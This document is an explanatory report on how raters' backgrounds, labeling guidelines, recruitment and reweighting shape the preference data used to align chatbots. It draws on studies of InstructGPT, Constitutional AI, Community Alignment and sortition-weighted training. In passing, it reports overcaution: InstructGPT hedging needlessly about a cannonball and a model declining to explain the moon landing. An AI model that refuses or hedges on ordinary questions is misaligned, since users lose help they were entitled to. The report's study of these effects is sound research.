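The opposing view is that rules can't settle the hard cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The company wants replies that are accurate, refer people to experts and don't cause anxiety. A reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors may be accurate but frightening, while one that promises the user is healthy is calming but may be wrong. A rater has to decide which aim matters most. If this view is right, rules settle only the easy cases and leave the disputed ones to raters, whose backgrounds are most likely to matter there.

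### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, while in descriptive labeling they give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey.

With descriptive labeling, groups with different beliefs should give different ratings, and their disagreement is useful information, although it can be hard to distinguish from carelessness. With prescriptive labeling, disagreement is a fault to fix, because either somebody misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. Descriptive labeling also requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population, while prescriptive labeling requires raters who know the guidelines well.

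Anthropic's 2022 preference data was closer to descriptive labeling, since workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but its few dozen main raters weren't a representative sample. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of middle ground, where the data neither represents a range of beliefs nor consistently reflects one.

To compare the methods, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

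| What raters received | Two raters gave the same label | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) | Largest possible average gap between two halves of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 74% | 0.20 | 50 points |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 | 52 points |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 | 12 points |

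The last column is calculated from the agreement figures, assuming the raters split into two equal groups with no disagreement within either group. With detailed guidelines, the average gap between any two equal groups of raters could not have exceeded 12 points, whether they were divided by politics, religion or country. The short definition did not limit the gap in this way, so a company that gives its raters only a sentence or two on what "harmful" means may be collecting their personal opinions.

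This is good evidence that guidelines can nearly eliminate the influence of raters' backgrounds, at least on a yes-or-no question about one subject. Chatbot guidelines have to cover almost any subject, and Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite research in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. They therefore recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive labeling.

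### InstructGPT's instructions and screening

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT were mostly prescriptive. Raters generally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but they could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or lending. Some rules directly countered national habits. For example, raters were not to assume that "football" meant American football or that "the president" meant the US president.

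For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to use their best judgment and asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The hardest part of the job was therefore descriptive, meaning that it recorded the raters' own preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge too much because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that the result depended on too many factors to predict. Raters of any nationality who followed the instruction could have caused this hedging.

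All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but pairs of contractors chose the same answer only about 73% of the time.

Screening is supposed to reduce disagreement by selecting people who already think like the company's staff. A test of agreement with the researchers, like OpenAI's, can also change the make-up of the pool, even if the company never asks about anyone's background. Suppose half the candidates belong to group A, whose members agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and half to group B, whose members agree 70% of the time. On a 40-question test with a pass mark of 75%, 84% of group A would pass but only 31% of group B, so the resulting pool would be 73% group A.

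There is little sign that screening had a large effect on InstructGPT. Raters whom OpenAI hired without a screening test liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened contractors did, and they agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time. But only about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinions, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment, so the researchers' and raters' values would seldom have conflicted.

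### Changing the rules and the raters together

The most direct way to compare the two influences is to give different guidelines to different kinds of people. *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) did this with 1,013 Americans recruited on Prolific, who decided whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. The researchers recruited similar numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, and randomly assigned each person one of four guidelines. Each of the 600 sentences received 16 labels, one for every combination of group and guideline.

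The researchers then tested two sets of small BERT models. They trained one set on about 17,000 sentences that earlier researchers had labeled, and the other on the new labels from a single group. The scores show how well a model predicted labels, with 100 as a perfect score:

| What counts as an argument | Significant differences between groups | Scores across the four groups, trained on earlier labels | Scores across the four groups, trained on the group's own labels |
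|---|---|---|---|
| Any opinionated claim | none | 59–63 | 65–72 |
| A claim for or against the topic | politics, gender | 65–67 | 39–79 |
| A claim backed by evidence or reasoning | politics, gender, age | 69–72 | 65–82 |
| A claim backed by evidence | politics, gender, age | 58–60 | 43–55 |

With the earlier labels, changing the guideline affected the scores more (11 to 13 points) than changing the group did (two to four points). Some of the guideline effect is unsurprising, because the guidelines had different requirements and the earlier labels followed the third one.

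The guideline also affected how much the raters' backgrounds mattered. Models trained on each group's own labels scored similarly under the first guideline and very differently under the second. Each model learned from only about 300 sentences, and the scoring method favors groups that mark more sentences as arguments, as conservative men did under three of the guidelines. The exact score ranges are therefore unreliable, but they suggest that an unbalanced pool of raters could have little effect under one guideline and cause problems under another.

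Stricter rules didn't make the groups more alike. The loosest guideline was the only one without significant differences between the groups, but agreement under it was low, so inconsistent labeling may have hidden a difference. The tests also appear to treat the labels as independent, though each person supplied nine or ten, which would make small differences look more certain than they are.

The detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues used worked much better, perhaps because those raters labeled 200 posts and had time to learn the rules. But more detail doesn't always help. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites a study in which varying the amount of detail in the guidelines changed the labels but didn't necessarily improve them.

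No comparable experiment seems to exist for chatbot answers, and spotting arguments is a narrower task than judging a reply about abortion or grief. But other research shows that the rules can affect a trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned people to five versions of a tool for labeling hate speech, and the version affected both the labels and the models trained on them.

Instructions can also influence people who write training examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 collections of test questions for language models and found that crowdworkers copied patterns from the sample questions in their instructions. Models trained on the crowdworkers' questions had trouble with questions that didn't follow those patterns. Geva and colleagues had found that models learn the habits of individual writers, but some of these apparent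 habits may come from the instructions. Similarly, a few samples in the guidelines could set the tone for thousands of example answers that contractors write for a chatbot.

### How often principles settle the choice

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much room raters have. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public to help write a chatbot's rules. These included being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers in two preference datasets, they asked GPT-4o which answer each principle favored, if either. Every pair then fell into one of three categories:

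- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- Conflict: some principles favor one answer, and some favor the other.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. If two groups of raters differed by 30 percentage points on those pairs and agreed on all the others, their overall choices would differ by only 4.5 to 6 points. A company might dismiss that gap as minor, but the reward model learns from individual answers, so its scores on disputed subjects could still reflect the preferences of whichever group supplied more ratings.

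In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, raters also went against the principles 29% of the time when the principles agreed. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles, and notes that the rules a company enforces can differ from the ones it writes down.

Anthropic's workers never saw these 21 principles, so neither description is quite fair to them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer a principle favored. In PKU-SafeRLHF, whose raters worked with 19 defined categories of harm, the figure was only 14%. This is consistent with the idea that specific rules leave raters less room for their own judgment, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

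When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the raters tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful, being obedient or protecting free speech. No principle won every time. To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers gave each principle a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts which principle will win. They then did the same for several models that judged the same answers:

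| Judge | Went against a consensus, Anthropic data | Pairs of principles ranked in the opposite order from the raters, Anthropic data | The same, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 29% | – | – |
| Reward models the researchers trained on each dataset | 22–23% | 14–21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 53% | 16% |

(GPT-4o's figure in the second column means little, because it also judged what each principle favored.)

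The reward models learned much of the raters' unwritten order of priorities. In Anthropic's data, the models went against a consensus less often than the raters did, which suggests that some of the raters' departures from it were random errors that training averaged out. A reward model can therefore learn raters' values from cases that rules leave open.

It is less clear whether assistants learn those priorities. The researchers tuned two small assistants with these reward models, and both ranked the principles very differently from the raters. But one went against a consensus 67% of the time in Anthropic's data, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have been bad at the test. The researchers also had the assistants choose between two answers instead of examining what they write.

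All these comparisons depend on inferring raters' reasons from their choices. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on. It cites one project, on detecting antisemitism, that required them to. If preference datasets included that information, a developer could see which choices followed a rule and which came from the rater's own judgment.

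### When a model applies the rules

AI feedback gives more influence to the people who write the rules. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, a model compares answers using a written list of principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model used one principle at a time instead of weighing them all together.

Suppose a judging model compares answers X and Y using a list of ten principles, of which three favor X, one favors Y and six favor neither. If the model draws one at random each time and follows it faithfully, X wins on three draws in ten and Y on one. On the other six, the model has to rely on its own leanings, so X could win anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time. Whoever writes the list can change the result by adding principles that favor one side, much as a developer can by hiring more raters from one group.

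Published constitutions and model specifications, which set out how a company wants its model to behave, let outsiders see and dispute the rules, but they don't always show who settled the difficult questions. Chalkidis found that developers' documents often don't make clear who chose a model's objectives, and that developers rarely explain in them which objective takes priority when objectives conflict. The companies may have unpublished rules for such conflicts. If they don't, a rater or a judging model has to decide.

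Under the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's late-2025 tests of political answers, liberal and conservative raters should give an answer the same grade, even if their own preferences differ. Both companies used models as graders, so no rater's politics directly affected the scores. But the choice of rule mattered a great deal, since the stricter test by Phan and colleagues gave far lower scores. These tests covered finished models, so they don't show what instructions the companies gave raters during training.

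Using a model as the judge also replaces many people's priorities with one set. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked principles in broadly similar ways, and all three tended to put supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top. Switching between these models might therefore add less variety than hiring raters from another country. The models' rankings differed noticeably from those of Anthropic's mostly American raters, so relabeling those raters' data with a model would probably change which answers are marked as better.

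People still influence models that learn from AI feedback. Human raters helped train many of the models that do the judging, and companies such as Anthropic still pay people to choose between answers. Some raters now write rules themselves. The hundreds of people on Katya's first project for Mercor wrote checklists of what made an answer good. A developer can have a model apply such a checklist to many more answers than its writer could rate, so a writer who thinks a good condolence letter should mention prayer, or should avoid it, could have more influence than someone who only compares two letters.

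## How are representative and international rater pools recruited?

Most rater pools behind well-known models were convenience samples, meaning the developer hired whoever was easy to find and passed its tests. A developer who wants raters to represent a wider public has to choose a target population, such as American adults or everyone who uses chatbots, and then a way to select people from it.

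### Four sampling methods

In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Researchers usually draw addresses or phone numbers at random. A random draw tends to match the population even on traits that nobody measures, so it should include about the right share of religious people even if no one asks about religion. It also lets researchers calculate a margin of error. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the margin for n people is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), or about three percentage points for 1,000 people. But the method is slow and expensive, and many people selected never reply. If nonrespondents differ from respondents, the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated margin.

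To draw a stratified sample, researchers divide the population into groups and select people at random within each. This guarantees a chosen number of people from every group, so a small minority can't be left out by chance. Researchers can also recruit extra members of a small group and give each one less weight in the overall result. The method requires a list that records each person's group, and it improves overall precision only slightly. If the groups explain a share R² of the variance in people's answers, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − R²). Raters' traits explained at most 10.6% of the variance in Hu and Collier's datasets, which would reduce a margin of 3.1 points only to 2.9.

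A quota sample also fixes each group's share, but fills the places with volunteers. This is fast and cheap, but the sample is only guaranteed to match the population on the chosen traits. Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample, for example, had too many graduates. Nobody knows how likely each person was to volunteer, so a quota sample has no margin of error in the strict sense.

Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do. Organizers typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw members by lot from those who accept, with quotas for traits such as age and sex. The lottery prevents organizers from choosing people they favor. Members usually hear from experts and discuss the question before deciding, so their conclusions show what the public might think after learning more, which may differ from what it thinks now. Meetings are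 expensive, so panels are small. With 100 members, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if everyone invited had accepted.

### How quickly groups run out of people

Quotas become hard to fill when they combine several traits. The table uses the 672 American raters in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, and leaves out answers such as "other" and "prefer not to say". A cell is one combination of traits, such as Black women under 35.

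| Traits combined | Cells | Average raters per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 4 | 168 |
| Age and gender (2) | 8 | 84 |
| Age, gender and ethnicity (4) | 32 | 21 |
| The same, plus education (4) | 128 | 5 |
| The same, plus politics (5) | 640 | 1 |

If the raters fell into the 640 cells at random, about 35% of the cells would be empty. Filling each cell with 100 people would take 64,000 raters for the United States alone.

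Real groups differ in size, which makes the problem worse. Among these raters, 44% are women, 12% are 55 or older, 7% are Hispanic and 8% have no education beyond secondary school. If the traits were unrelated, you would expect 0.2 raters to have all four.

Researchers usually set a separate quota for each trait, which is much easier than filling one for every combination of traits. But the mix of traits can then be unrepresentative. For example, a pool can be half women and half over 45 even if every rater over 45 is a man.

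### The Community Alignment raters

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset in two rounds during 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labeling platform hired the raters and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

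Raters chose the best of four replies, first for prompts the researchers supplied and then for prompts the raters wrote. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing. They were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. Röttger and colleagues call this kind of labeling descriptive, and it lets raters' backgrounds influence their choices.

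The same paper describes both these raters and the 15,000 participants in the five-country survey, but they are separate groups. YouGov recruited the survey participants and matched them to each country's population far more closely than the labeling platform could match its raters.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the platform a different target population, asking it to recruit raters who matched each country's generative AI users on age, gender and education, and national figures on ethnicity. The first round fell well short, so the second concentrated on the missing groups. Even then, 69% of the Indian raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call.

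The researchers then selected a balanced subset for each country, using an algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed for choosing citizens' assemblies. The subsets come within five percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except that the share of people over 55 in France and Italy is off by up to ten points. Balancing left out 1,388 raters (39%).

| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Aged 55 or over | No education beyond secondary school | Gave no left–right position |
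|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 350 | 18% | 9% | 28% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 16% | 16% | 52% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 17% | 8% | 40% |

(The last three columns describe the balanced subsets.)

The researchers gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. They didn't try to balance politics, and matching people on age, gender and ethnicity did not make the American subset more politically balanced. In that subset, 34% of raters lean left and 15% lean right, compared with 33% and 17% of all the American raters.

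### Preferences that no answer reflects

Even a representative pool of raters can't express a preference that none of the answers reflects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included one expressing traditional values, compared with 60% of sets in which a model wrote four differing replies at once. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

Collecting more ordinary replies is inefficient. If every request were alike, a 15% chance of at least one traditional reply in four would mean that each reply had about a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Raising the 15% to 60% would then take about 23 replies, far more than anyone could comfortably compare. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help either.

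Zhang and colleagues call their alternative negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of reply makes a second reply of that kind less likely. For Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 wrote three differing replies and one ordinary reply to each opening prompt, then four differing replies on every later turn.

To see how much the choice of replies affects training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and paired them with three different sets of replies. GPT-4o played the part of a rater who always prefers one value, such as tradition. The researchers trained Llama models on its choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' replies with the original models'. A score of 50% means that training hadn't moved the model toward the value. These are the results for the larger Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

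| Preferred value | Ordinary replies from one model | Ordinary replies from 21 models | Differing replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

With ordinary replies, training barely taught the model to favor traditional values, even though the simulated rater favored only those values. Using replies from 21 models helped little, presumably because they expressed much the same values. Differing replies helped in nearly every test. One exception was a smaller Llama model that was given ten examples in its prompt instead of being trained, which scored 43% on survival values with differing replies and 49% with replies from the 21 models.

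The simulated rater was far more consistent than any real pool of raters, and the same model graded the results. The experiment therefore shows what can be learned from a set of replies, but real raters who disagree would have a weaker effect. The replies may also leave out some preferences, since a model determines the range of values they cover. The researchers also kept politics, health and human rights out of the prompts they supplied. Raters could raise these subjects themselves, but then few people would have judged the same prompt.

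### Asking the public for rules

A developer can also ask a public panel what rules a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with 1,002 American adults. A survey company recruited the panel to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match on race. The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

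Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and rules the training method couldn't implement, such as having the AI report crimes.

Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. Given the groups' published sizes of 708 and 386 (which add up to more than 1,002), 83% of participants support it overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, below the cutoff of about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

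*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller voting group but gives little protection to a minority within either group. If 35 people in the larger group shared a religion and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.95.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence of what public input changes.

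The changes were modest. Both models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also explained why the moon landing was real, a question the other model declined to answer. Raters found both about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly favored the model with Anthropic's rules, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.)

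The public's rules also did not move the model left or right. On the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, its answers matched those of every political group two to three points less closely than the other model's did, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. This makes sense if the panel, a cross-section of Americans, wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared its opinions.

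Huang and colleagues didn't ask the panel what to do when rules conflict, so the model had to settle those cases. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear how to write a constitution fairly with broad public input, and they propose another method for generating one.

### OpenAI's international panel

OpenAI asked people to judge examples, then used their judgments to revise its rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a panel of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. As in Community Alignment, the replies covered different views by design.

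A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Model Spec, because GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences and may have relied on them when the rules were vague.

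Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company adopted a change on political content for a broad audience, but not proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants. Its account doesn't compare models trained before and after the change, so the effect on behavior is less clear than in Anthropic's experiment.

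The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turns into checklists for 986 prompts. On average, about 17 people contributed to each checklist, fewer than one per country. A shorter version of each checklist keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the pool's dominant views. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The checklist requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, a view some religious parents would reject.

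In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the reply with the higher checklist score just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often than they matched individual choices, in about 75% of comparisons.

### Local raters in six Asian countries

A large panel spread over many countries may have too few people in any one of them to judge local customs. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) instead had regional teams write and judge test material for their own countries. The resulting 6,448 prompts are in eight languages and cover Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. They are intended for testing models, not training them.

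Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture. In one, a user shows a clock and asks, "Should I gift this?" The gift is physically harmless, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Raters therefore judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately. A reply that encourages a traveler to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore, where importing one is illegal, would fail on safety.

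Three people judged each reply. India had 12 raters, four each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and all the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu. Random selection wouldn't have solved this problem, because about one in seven Indians is Muslim, so a random group of four would include no Muslims 54% of the time. In Singapore, the rater groups were Malay and Tamil, although most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese.

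Agreement among such small groups is hard to interpret. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. High agreement could mean a country has a clear norm or that its raters came from similar backgrounds. South Korean raters agreed more on English prompts (above 0.9) than on Korean ones (about 0.5), but different people judged the two sets. A vendor supplied the raters for English, while nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, judged the Korean replies.

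Pluralis also found that in five of the six countries, all but Taiwan, 18 to 29% of the models' replies in local languages were badly ungrammatical, compared with less than 2% in English. If preference datasets in these languages contain similar replies, raters may often be choosing the most readable reply, regardless of the values it expresses.

### People whom recruitment still misses

Requiring English narrows an international pool. Every Community Alignment rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the platform's staff had to check the written explanations. OpenAI's participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English. In Brazil or India, this requirement favors people with more education, which may be partly why Zhang and colleagues had such trouble balancing their sample by education.

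Online recruitment also excludes people without internet access, whatever quotas it uses. This matters less for a developer whose target population is current chatbot users.

Developers can't set quotas for traits that people won't disclose. In the balanced Italian subset of Community Alignment, 20% of raters preferred not to state their politics and another 31% said they didn't think of themselves in left–right terms. A quota based on the remaining half could misrepresent the country, since people who decline to answer may have different views. Zhang and colleagues publish no breakdown by religion.

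When a dataset records enough traits about each rater, many raters have a unique combination, and an acquaintance could recognize them even without a name. Raters for Community Alignment were told not to reveal identifying information, but they were also encouraged to discuss religion, family, work or politics. A developer can protect raters by publishing broader categories, such as "over 45" instead of an exact age, but this leaves other researchers with less detail for checking or reweighting the pool.

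## Can reweighting or robust training correct an unrepresentative pool?

A developer with an unrepresentative pool of raters can try to correct for this after collecting the data, either by reweighting the raters' judgments or by training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst (group-robust training). Both are cheaper than recruiting new raters, but neither can add information that the dataset lacks.

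### Weighting the two-group example

Survey researchers often reweight by post-stratification. They sort people into groups after collecting their answers, then give each person this weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

In the two-group example, group A (70% of the pool) prefers answer X 80% of the time, and group B prefers it 30% of the time. If the target population is evenly split, each member of group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and each member of group B gets 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. These weights lower the pool's overall preference for X from 65% to 55%, the same as in an evenly split pool.

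To use the weights in training, a developer multiplies each comparison's effect on the model by its rater's weight. The reward gap then falls from +0.62 to +0.20. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes copying judgments instead. Here, three copies of each group A judgment and seven of each group B judgment would balance the groups.

Reweighting changes how much each group's ratings count, but it doesn't measure how much an answer matters to anyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward across users, so even perfect weights only reproduce the preferences a representative pool would have reported.

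Weighting also makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people. By the formula for the effective number of raters, 100 raters with weights of 0.71 and 1.67 are worth 84 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly when group B is scarcer:

| Group B's share of the pool | Weight for group A | Weight for group B | Effective raters per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 5 | 36 |
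| 5% | 0.53 | 10 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 4 |

### Estimating preferences for very small groups

Gelman (2007) warns in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* that matching a population on several traits at once can require thousands of cells, one for each combination of traits. Many of these cells will have only a few raters or none. Post-stratification would give the few raters in a cell large weights, however unusual their preferences, and it can't correct for an empty cell.

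Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps. A statistical model first estimates the preference in every cell, partly from raters in similar cells. For example, its estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on the other women, older people and Hispanic people in the pool. The researcher then averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the target population.

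Cells with fewer raters borrow more from the others. Slides by Si give a simplified formula in which every cell borrows from the overall average:

estimate = (cell's average + δ × overall average) / (1 + δ)

Here δ is the variance of choices within the cell, divided by the product of the number of raters in the cell and the variance between cells. Suppose the overall preference for X is 55%, choices within a cell have a variance of 0.25, and the cells' true preferences have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01). If four of a cell's five raters choose X, δ is 5 and the estimate is 59%, rather than 80%. If 80 of 100 raters choose X, δ is 0.25 and the estimate is 75%. In practice, researchers estimate the variances from the data, and the guide to the statistics software Stan recommends multilevel models for deciding how much to borrow.

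MRP is harder to apply to preference data than to surveys, because survey respondents all answer the same question, while many preference pairs have only one rater. A developer could train a reward model that also takes the rater's traits into account, then average its scores over the population's mix of traits. *PEBS* (2026) applies a similar idea to individuals, adjusting a reward model's scores for each participant in PRISM. But before any adjustment, that reward model correctly predicted only 64% of new participants' choices.

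### Weights from a lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested a form of reweighting on language models. Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), treats the PRISM participants like volunteers for a citizens' assembly.

DemPO starts with 1,394 people and considers panels of 145 that resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category must come within 10% of its target, so a target of 20% allows 18% to 22%. No larger panel could meet all the quotas.

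Many different panels satisfy these quotas, so DemPO sets up a lottery among them. It uses the same algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used to balance Community Alignment. The algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same quota traits get the same chance.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of selection. In both cases, they divided each person's weight among that person's comparisons, so raters who made more comparisons didn't count for more.

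With a single trait, the soft panel's weights are equivalent to post-stratification. Suppose a pool of 100 has 70 people in group A and 30 in group B, and a panel takes ten from each. Each member of group A then has a 14% chance of selection, and each member of group B has a 33% chance. These chances are in the same ratio as the post-stratification weights that would balance the two groups, 0.71 and 1.67.

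Sana and colleagues also proved that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's average objective over all possible draws. Let k be the panel's size, pᵢ the chance of selecting rater i, and Lᵢ the model's average loss (its error in training) on that rater's comparisons. A hard panel's loss is the sum of its members' Lᵢ, divided by k. Across all draws, rater i contributes Lᵢ / k with probability pᵢ, so:

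expected hard loss = (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ) / k

Every panel has k members, so the raters' chances of selection add up to k. The expression is therefore an average of all the raters' losses, weighted by those chances, which is the soft panel's loss.

The researchers used DPO to train copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on four datasets: the hard panel, the soft panel, the full pool and PRISM's representative sample of Americans. They then tested the models against 75 rules from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Americans voted on rules for a chatbot. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers five times.

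| Training data | People | Preference pairs | Times training used each pair | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's model beat it 52.0%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

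### Why did one panel beat the average of all panels?

The hard panel's success probably has little to do with representing Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain, because country wasn't among the quotas. A married, Protestant retiree in Britain could fill a place meant for a similar American. PRISM's own US sample was arguably more representative of Americans, but the hard panel's model beat that sample's model 57.6% of the time.

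The judging adds further doubt. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the same answers mostly agreed with each other, but that doesn't show the public would agree with them. Training also started from models that hadn't yet learned to behave as assistants, so GPT-5.2 may have ranked answers higher for being generally better as well as for agreeing more closely with the rules.

The soft panel's objective is the average over all possible hard panels, so any single hard panel gives a noisier version of the same training signal. If representativeness explained the hard panel's success, the soft panel should have done about as well as a typical hard panel. The researchers drew only one hard panel, so its success may have been luck. The published margins of error don't account for this, because they come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, not from drawing more panels.

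Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so smaller datasets were repeated more often. The models that were trained on their data 20 and 12 times came first and second, ahead of the two that were trained on theirs twice. Sana and colleagues tried to rule this out by retraining the top two with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as the other models' did. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the retraining still repeated each pair about 12 times for the hard panel and seven times for the US sample.

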